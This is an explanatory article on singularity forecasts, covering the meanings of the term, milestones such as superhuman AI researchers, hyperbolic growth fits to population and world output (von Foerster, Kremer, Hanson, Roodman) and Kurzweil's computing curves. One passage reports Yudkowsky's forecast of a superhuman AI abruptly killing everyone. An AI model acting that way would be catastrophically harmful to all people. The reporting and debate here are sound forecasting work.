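# Forecasts of a technological singularity, and whether people alive today can change its date

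## What a singularity forecast predicts

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more capable than people drive technical progress so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Mathematicians, computer scientists, science-fiction writers and economists have since tried to predict when it would happen, and their dates range from the end of the twentieth century to beyond the end of the twenty-first. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about technology, but a good deal of it arises because forecasters often use "the singularity" to mean different events.

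### Three meanings of the word

The earliest recorded use of the term is second-hand. John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, died in February 1957. In a 1958 memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that the acceleration made it look as if "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He recorded little else about the idea, and his sentence mentions only the pace of change, not thinking machines.

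In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) developed accelerating change into a full theory. He describes the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He also conceded that there is no rupture mathematically, because growth rates stay finite, though enormous. The change would look like a break only to people too slow to keep up with it.

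Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, used "singularity" in a different sense, to mean a limit to prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls it "a point where our models must be discarded". Its cause would be the creation of minds greater than human ones, which Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. He reported that novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully kept reaching a point beyond which they could say nothing. Vinge saw that he was departing from von Neumann, who seemed to him to be "still thinking of normal progress". Kurzweil rejects this limit and thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

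The remaining meaning is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and improvement gets ever faster. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine better than any they could design, including itself. Its successor can do the same, and the machines keep improving as long as each one uses this ability.

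Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and machines take over that work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would fit within four years, though physical limits would cut it short. Chalmers also pointed out that either explosion could happen without the other, since a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent.

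The same forecast of a singularity can be right under one meaning of the word and wrong under another. Suppose computers, medicine and manufacturing improve at an accelerating rate for another fifty years, but no machine ever beats the best human engineers at designing machines. Daily life might well change faster than anyone could absorb, which is roughly what Ulam described. But the intelligence explosion Good predicted would not have happened, and Vinge would not count this as a singularity. He considered this possibility and called the result "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

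The meanings also conflict as methods of forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided ideas about the singularity into much the same three schools and argued that their modest claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. His example was someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. If minds whose actions people cannot predict are running the world by then, the prediction is worthless. If those minds speed up research, the old trend line is too slow. At best, then, a trend can predict when such machines will arrive, but it can't reliably predict what happens afterward.

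### What forecasters date instead

Nobody could confirm that a rupture in history happened on a particular day, so forecasters mostly predict the dates of more specific events instead. These events are defined precisely enough that people could at least argue about whether they had happened. Four of them are common in forecasts.

| Milestone | Definition | Must anyone put the machines to use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
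| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI | Only in AI research, and even there a preference is enough |
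| Explosive economic growth | The economy grows roughly ten times faster than before | Yes, on a huge scale |

HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers, the largest of which is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Its combined answers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116. The HLMI question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". As defined, the two milestones are close to equivalent, and HLMI is if anything the harder one, since machines that can do every task can presumably fill every occupation. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the 69-year gap is far too large for that to explain. Whatever the cause, an expert date is ambiguous unless it is quoted with the question the experts were answering.

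Neither milestone is itself a singularity. AI Impacts asked a smaller group how likely technological progress would be to speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, if HLMI existed. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Based on these medians, HLMI could arrive in 2047 and the speed-up might still not have happened by the 2070s.

A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower target. It has to surpass humans only at AI research, the work that matters most for Good's feedback loop, so it could arrive while machines were still poor at plumbing or nursing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it as its main milestone. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They forecast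 the two events separately, though they regard them as close together.

Even a well-measured trend may not show when a milestone will arrive, because the point on the trend that corresponds to the milestone may be unknown. One popular measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's group had used time horizons to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading AI company would find harder to give up than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the three admitted that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to such a system, or whether any finite one would.

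A jump in economic growth differs from the other stand-ins because it requires people to use the technology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes explosive growth as a roughly tenfold acceleration. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that output growth could climb towards 20–30% a year if machines did every economically valuable task. That figure comes with the condition "if implemented", which matters because factories take time to build and laws and habits take time to change, so growth could lag years behind capability.

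A singularity could also fail to show up in economic output at all. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI abruptly kills everyone. If Yudkowsky is right, an economist watching output for signs of a singularity would see nothing unusual until it was too late, so slow growth is evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast but hardly any evidence against Yudkowsky's.

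### Which growth curves contain a date

Many singularity forecasts start from a growth curve, and whether the curve can give a date depends largely on its type. Let $A$ be the growing quantity, such as computing power, economic output or the ability of AI systems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the standard equations for the growth of $A$, where the constant $k$ sets the overall speed.

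**Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time. The rate of increase is proportional to the amount already there:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA$$

However long this continues, $A$ is finite on every date, so the curve alone doesn't single out a year. To get a date, the forecaster has to add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and find when the curve crosses it. Even a large error in the threshold moves the date surprisingly little. If computing power doubles every year, setting the threshold a thousand times too low makes the date only about ten years too early. A more serious problem is that crossing the threshold may not change anything, in which case the date has no significance.

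**Hyperbolic growth** has a doubling time that keeps shrinking:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r, \qquad r > 1$$

Here each doubling of $A$ more than doubles its rate of increase, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In Solomonoff's series, for example, if $r = 2$ and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the curve reaches infinity at year four. This is the only one of the three curves with a singularity in the mathematical sense, so it is the only one that gives a date without a threshold. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster fitted a curve of this kind to world population and read a date off it.

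**Logistic growth**, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

While $A$ is small, the subtracted term has little effect. At one hundredth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of the exponential rate, and no one could realistically detect the ceiling from measurements. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, and the date it reaches that point could be called a singularity. According to Yudkowsky, an old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as this moment of fastest progress, just before the slowdown. He objected that the FAQ gave no argument for why the moment would matter. The definition is also far from what Good or Vinge meant.

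Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. If $dA/dt = A\log A$, then $A$ grows doubly exponentially, so it eventually overtakes every exponential but always remains finite. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, preferred this form, and according to Ord he doubted that a finite world could ever produce infinite knowledge. Because this curve has no singularity, his dates have to come from thresholds.

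The date on which a hyperbola goes vertical is a date by which something must have interrupted the trend, which could be a transformation of the world or a shortage of electricity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. Physicists treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must fail before that point, and he suggests reading growth models in the same way. The curve could still describe an enormous rise in capability before it stops fitting, if the limit on capability lies many orders of magnitude above the present level.

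### Predicting a date and choosing one

Once a forecaster has picked a milestone and found a defensible way to date it, the forecast is an estimate of when the milestone would arrive if nobody set out to change the date. Most forecasts don't cover the separate question of whether anyone can change it.

The November 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues is the clearest example of a conditional forecast. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or at least to pace it. They are predicting what will happen without a slowdown while arguing for one. Five of the group's forecasters and collaborators had taken a similar approach a year earlier in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending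 that branch from roughly the same premises.

Other forecasts include the same kind of condition, but less prominently. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Each premise of Chalmers's argument for superintelligence holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of interest, and people deciding to prevent the research.

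Dropping the condition doesn't answer the second question either. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of a milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows things down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. That figure mixes a judgement about technology with a guess about politics, and it doesn't show how long the slowdown would delay the milestone. This counterfactual delay is the difference between the date on which something happens and the date on which it would have happened without a given action. Nobody can observe both dates, which makes estimating the delay harder than forecasting the milestone.

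Vinge thought that trying to prevent the singularity was hopeless. He argued that automation brings such military and economic advantages that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets there first. In the same paper he wrote that "we are the initiators", with some freedom to set the initial conditions, by which he meant making things go less badly. Neither remark settles whether people can change the date. An inevitable event can still come sooner or later, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel maintains that this is true of the singularity. Even a ban that collapsed after ten years might have delayed it by several years.

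## Curves fitted to population and world output

If world population or output grows along a hyperbola, a forecaster can date a singularity without assuming anything about computers. Several researchers have fitted such a curve to historical estimates of population or output and read off the year in which it reaches infinity. The best-known attempt gave a date of November 2026.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

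Let $y$ be the size of the population or the economy, and suppose that it grows as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^{1+B}$$

where $a$ and $B$ are constants. This is Ord's hyperbolic equation with $r = 1 + B$. Dividing both sides by $y$ gives a growth rate of $a\,y^B$, so $B$ measures how strongly growth speeds up with size. If $B = 0$, the growth rate never changes and the curve is exponential. If $B = 1$, the growth rate doubles whenever $y$ doubles.

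For any $B$ above zero, moving the $y$ terms to one side and integrating gives

$$y^{-B} = aB\,(T - t)$$

where $T$ is a constant that depends on the starting size. As time passes, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at $t = T$. The left-hand side can only reach zero if $y$ becomes infinite. Solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \left[aB\,(T - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

The growth rate at any moment is $g = 1/[B(T-t)]$, so the time left until infinity is $T-t = 1/(Bg)$. An economy growing at 3% a year has about 33 years left if $B = 1$ and about 330 if $B = 0.1$. Even a small $B$ gives a finite date, though a much later one.

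Exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, so does their total. For $B$ to be above zero, one large population has to do something that two small ones can't. The usual explanation is that its members share ideas. Everyone can use the idea of a plough at once, even though only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

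In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from two units to six, and output goes up ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would have doubled every generation.

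### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often use a logistic curve for populations, because crowding makes survival harder. The engineers accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles, but argued that it could fail for a species that communicates. Its members can form coalitions until they face nature almost as a single player, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. Their best fit was

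$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The exponent corresponds to a $B$ of about 1, and 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%, over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

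Actual population diverged from the curve well before that date. The table compares the equation's predictions with actual population. The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from data compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

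The real population was slightly ahead of the curve for three decades after the equation was published, but the equation later failed. It gives a population of about 205 billion for the start of 2026.

The growth rate showed that the forecast was failing before the population total did. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman points out. On the curve, it should have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The world's population in 1990 was still close to the forecast, though the growth rate had stopped rising some twenty years earlier.

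To support the date, von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Much of this improvement comes from the shape of the curve. The time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so the same percentage error in measured growth produces a smaller error in years as the date gets closer. Charlemagne and Elizabeth would both have been wrong by about a quarter of the time remaining.

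### Why population left the curve

Kremer gave the feedback an economic basis. In the simplest version of the model, output is $A p^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is the level of technology, $p$ is population, and $\alpha$ is less than one because land is limited. Adding people lowers income per person. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises or falls until income returns to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people and leaves them no richer. Each person also has the same chance $g$ of inventing something, which makes the growth rate of technology $gp$. Together these assumptions give

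$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is a hyperbola with $B = 1$. Kremer tested it on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2023 if it starts from the 1960 population and in 2026 if it starts from the 1990 population, though the paper doesn't calculate a doomsday date itself.

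Some other evidence for the link between people and ideas doesn't depend on prehistoric growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice caps melted, and rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island from one another. On Kremer's model, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced fastest. By 1500 their ranking by technology matched their ranking by area. Tasmania lacked even the boomerangs and fire-making of mainland Australia, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The two rankings would match by chance once in 120 times. Still, five regions make a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

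The model also explains why the hyperbola ended. In Kremer's fuller version, population can grow only so fast. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. The explanations Kremer cites include more education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more income for each hour they spend raising children. On this account, the population explosion was bound to end, because the feedback that sped it up eventually made people rich enough to have fewer children.

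Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to slightly over two children, perhaps through laws or heavy taxes. The world's fertility rate fell most of the way to that level without any such worldwide mechanism, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. By having fewer children, billions of parents postponed the population singularity indefinitely, though very few of them can have intended to change its date.

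### Fitting world output instead

Economic output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed, so later researchers fitted curves to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, did so in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), using 54 estimates that go back two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, while a sum of four exponential curves missed by 1.8%.

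Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In the version he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, output would then double every one to three weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson suggests that this faster growth might begin within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

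A series of such jumps could become a singularity in the mathematical sense, though a single jump is not one. Suppose every mode is a hundred times faster than the last and continues for about the same number of doublings. Each mode then lasts about a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, much like the doublings in Solomonoff's series.

The timing is far less certain than the size of the jump. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as some earlier mode had. Depending on which earlier mode he used, the simpler model put the next transition in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, while his preferred model gave 1976 or 1996. He was extrapolating from two to four past cases. The preferred model also implies that in 2020 the world economy would be halfway through the change from farming to industry and growing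 at about 5.5% a year. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) returned to the single hyperbola and added randomness. In the model, each plague or lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so a small shock can shift the take-off by thousands of years. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one of twenty simulated histories and still hadn't by 5000 CE in others. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a $B$ of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that output never explodes is about $10^{-69}$.

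Figures like that assume the model has the right form, and Roodman's own tests show that it doesn't quite. He refitted the model at various points in history, using only earlier data, and compared its predictions with what came next. Output was well above the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been below them since 1960. The smooth curve behind the 2047 date has the economy growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual average of the previous two decades. It also has output reaching \$500 trillion in 2037. Output was \$74 trillion in 2019, so it would have to grow by about 11% a year for eighteen years to reach that level.

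The date depends heavily on which series the researcher fits and when the data stop.

| Fit | Series | Year of infinity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from 1 CE to the 1950s | 2026 |
| Kremer (calculated from his coefficient) | Population, from 1 million BCE to 1990 | 2023 or 2026 |
| Hanson's rejected hyperbola | Output, from 2 million BCE to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman | Output, from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
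| Roodman | Output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | Population, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

Roodman's two fits to world output use the same method and the same series, but one includes nineteen more years of data. Adding those years moved the projected date sixteen years later. If growth had stopped accelerating but the older data still bent the fitted curve upward, one would expect the date to recede like this, almost as fast as time passes.

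Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. New ideas take time to spread, and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. In one simulation he added natural resources that the growing economy used up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash, which is a much weaker claim than a predicted date.

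### How much of the data is guesswork

All of these fits rely on figures for periods when few people kept count. Ancient Rome and China held censuses, but for most places and times historians have to infer population from archaeology and from how many people a given type of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote of the early estimates in their 1978 atlas: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer and Roodman both take most of their older population figures from that atlas.

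In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced these numbers to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined newer archaeological data and found that the best-grounded series were, if anything, weakly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times.

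The apparent acceleration in early population growth could come from an error in a single estimate. In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the average growth rate rises from about 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 were one and a half times as high, or 255 million, the rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration would disappear. An error of that size is quite possible, because the margins Roodman uses, from a database built for climate modelling, are plus or minus 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

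Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors should hide a link between population size and growth, because an undercount in one period makes the population look small and its later growth look fast. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover errors that all run in the same direction. Kremer also found the same pattern in three other sets of population estimates. That evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Roodman notes, people who compile such estimates have long copied and adjusted one another's figures.

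Estimates of premodern output add little independent evidence. Roodman multiplies population by income per person, which he sets at a subsistence level of \$400 a year in 10,000 BCE. Between the few later dates with income estimates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. For most of history, the output curve is therefore the population curve with a small adjustment. When Roodman shifted all the figures up or down by their error margins, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But that test moves every ancient figure in the same direction, so it doesn't show how the date would change if one figure were wrong relative to its neighbours, which is the error that matters in the calculation above.

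Garfinkel argues that a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola. If growth followed a hyperbola, acceleration is normal for the human economy and the slowdown since 1960 is the anomaly. If there was only one jump, growth moved from one steady rate to a higher one, and the curve gives no reason to expect a second jump.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too noisy to use, but thought that losing them removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He also argued that a model made of several exponentials ought to fit better whether or not it is true, because it has more adjustable numbers, and that growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel answered that growth would also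 accelerate in the middle of a one-off transition, so the data since 1500 fit both accounts. That seems right to the extent that the dispute is about the distant past.

Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means $B = 1$. Roodman replied that any $B$ above zero produces a singularity and that his own estimate was 0.55, so rejecting $B = 1$ doesn't reject a singularity. The derivation above supports this. But the reply doesn't defend the predicted date, because a small enough $B$ puts the singularity centuries away. It also doesn't establish that $B$ was above zero before modern times. When Garfinkel ran a regression on population up to 1700, the plausible values of $B$ ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means plain exponential growth. He put little weight on the result because the data are so bad.

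Roodman and Hanson disagree less than this suggests. Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and his own model gave a low probability to the growth seen in the nineteenth century. But he argues that a history of sudden jumps isn't reassuring. Hanson's growth modes describe such a history, and they led him to predict faster growth than most people who use a hyperbola would be willing to quantify.

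### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about von Foerster's equation, argues that the break around 1960 could be temporary. For most of history, a richer society could feed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Industrial societies instead turned their extra wealth into machines and higher incomes. A tractor does the work of many farm labourers but can't invent anything, so the number of inventors no longer rose with output. If AI could do research, money would buy computers to run more researchers, their discoveries would produce more money, and growth could become hyperbolic again.

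In the equation, falling fertility pushed $B$ down towards zero, and AI would raise it. Alexander's argument requires that more spending on computing buys more research, but not that AI is much cleverer than people. The rest of the loop also has to work. If discoveries depend on slow experiments, or if each one is much harder than the last, extra researchers may not speed up growth enough. Alexander expects the process to hit some other bottleneck eventually. Whether extra research speeds up progress enough is also a question, on a smaller scale, when AI is used to improve AI.

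If he is right, the old curve still doesn't give the new date. The 2026 and 2047 forecasts assume that the feedback never stopped, but it did. If it resumed, it would start from whatever size the economy had reached by then. It would probably also run at a different speed, because the historical value of $B$ reflects the roughly twenty years it takes to raise a human inventor, whereas a company can copy software in minutes.

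The long record is more useful for testing the assumption that growth will continue at its current rate. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes this case without relying on any particular curve. Growth is far faster now than it was a thousand years ago, and nobody fully understands why it sped up or why it then held steady, so 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration. Garfinkel's criticisms don't undermine that argument, because it relies only on the one acceleration that everyone accepts. But the argument doesn't give a date, and a forecaster who wants one has to estimate when machines will be able to do the work of inventors.

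## Curves fitted to technology

Ray Kurzweil extends the trend of falling computing prices to estimate when machines will be able to do the work of inventors. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he has kept both dates since. Forecasters now rely most on a different curve, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Both curves are roughly exponential, so no point on them stands out, and forecasters must choose a threshold to get a date.

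### From cheaper computing to 2045

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) starts his theory from evolution, in which each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage builds on. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and people now use that technology to create better technology. For instance, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips.

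Kurzweil's main measure of progress is the number of calculations per second that \$1,000 will buy. In his 2001 essay, he plotted it for dozens of twentieth-century machines and found that it doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years until the mid-1960s and every year by 2000. He attributes the shrinking doubling time partly to people spending more on improving computing as it becomes more useful.

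No single technology could have sustained this growth for a century. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil counts five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve. Engineers eventually couldn't shrink vacuum tubes further and still maintain the vacuum, but by then they had transistors. He argues that as one technology nears its limits, the pressure to find a replacement grows, so successive S-curves combine into one long exponential.

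To get a date from this curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. His 2001 essay assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection, or $2 \times 10^{16}$ per second in all. He expected \$1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. He expected the software to take a few years longer, with help from scans that showed how the brain works, and so arrived at 2029.

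The 2045 date is based on a different threshold. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil assumed that \$1,000 would buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second by the mid-2040s and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform $10^{35}$ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains, at a revised $10^{16}$ each, perform $10^{26}$, so the machines would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion, which does not follow from the curve. A threshold of a million would have made the predicted date as much as ten years earlier.

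Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his law of accelerating returns and his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but it lowers the threshold for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his earlier promise that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In 2024 he wrote of a gain in the millions. A thousandfold reduction equals about ten doublings, but the date did not change, so it is hard to see 2045 as the result of a calculation.

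Computing power per dollar has also fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card in 2023, cost about \$1,600 and performed about $8 \times 10^{13}$ standard calculations per second. This is nearly 400 times less per dollar than Kurzweil expected for that year, or about 50 times less with the coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use. AI still advanced quickly, partly because companies spent billions of dollars on computers instead of waiting for \$1,000 machines to catch up. How soon a given amount of computing becomes available therefore depends on how much people decide to spend as well as on its price.

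### Whether another S-curve always follows

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected more than a dozen lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, and used the gaps between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic. On that fit, the rate of change had already peaked and would decline from then on.

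Kurzweil replies that when one paradigm's S-curve levels off, another paradigm takes over. This happened four times in computing, but it doesn't happen in every technology. Travel got faster as railways, propeller aircraft and jets replaced older transport, but the supersonic Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s. Faster airliners were possible, but too few people would pay for them.

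Early data can't settle which kind of curve a technology is on. Suppose that some measure of ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Compare it with a logistic curve that starts at the same point and the same speed but has a ceiling of 1,000:

$$E(t) = 2^t, \qquad L(t) = \frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 2^{-t}}$$

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
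| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 17 |

If each measurement could be off by 20%, seven years of data would fit both curves. Seven years later, the curves differ by a factor of 17. A forecaster who wants to know when the measure will reach 10,000 would find that only one curve ever gets there, in year 13.

Over the first seven years, a curve with a ceiling of a million would produce nearly the same numbers as one with a ceiling of 1,000, so the early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. An engineer might know of a physical limit from other evidence, such as the size of an atom. Modis instead inferred a limit from the curve itself. His logistic fit had the odd implication that the universe is about halfway through its life, but a list of turning points is weak evidence for that.

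### What lists of inventions leave out

The lists depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone, and people know more about recent events and find more of them important. If a historian picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. On the logarithmic axes that Kurzweil uses, these gaps form a straight line of acceleration. A historian who had chosen events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the acceleration culminating in 1500.

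Kurzweil was accused of picking events to suit his theory. He responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, many of them collected by Modis, and showing that the events in every list come closer together over time. This clears him of the charge but doesn't remove the bias towards the recent past, since nearly all the people who drew up the lists lived in the twentieth century.

The historian David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues that histories of technology record when people invented things and neglect what they went on using. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, though most timelines place it in the eighteenth century. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with some 600,000 horses. The world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. Edgerton was writing about histories of technology in general, but a chart of milestones has the same fault,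 because it would look the same if hardly anyone had ever used the inventions on it.

Kurzweil's 2005 book compares how long inventions took to reach a quarter of Americans, from 35 years for the telephone to 16 for the personal computer and seven for the web. These figures on use are a fair answer to the claim that he only counts inventions. But he chose light electronic goods in a rich country, and the later ones could build on the earlier ones. The web, for example, reached people over wires that telephone companies had already run to their houses. Slow adoption could delay explosive economic growth, but not the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

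### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the 2045 date more directly in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware running the software of the time would only produce the same results sooner. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out their argument that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to build something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have to speed up enormously to provide the first of these by 2045, and they didn't expect the other two to arrive sooner.

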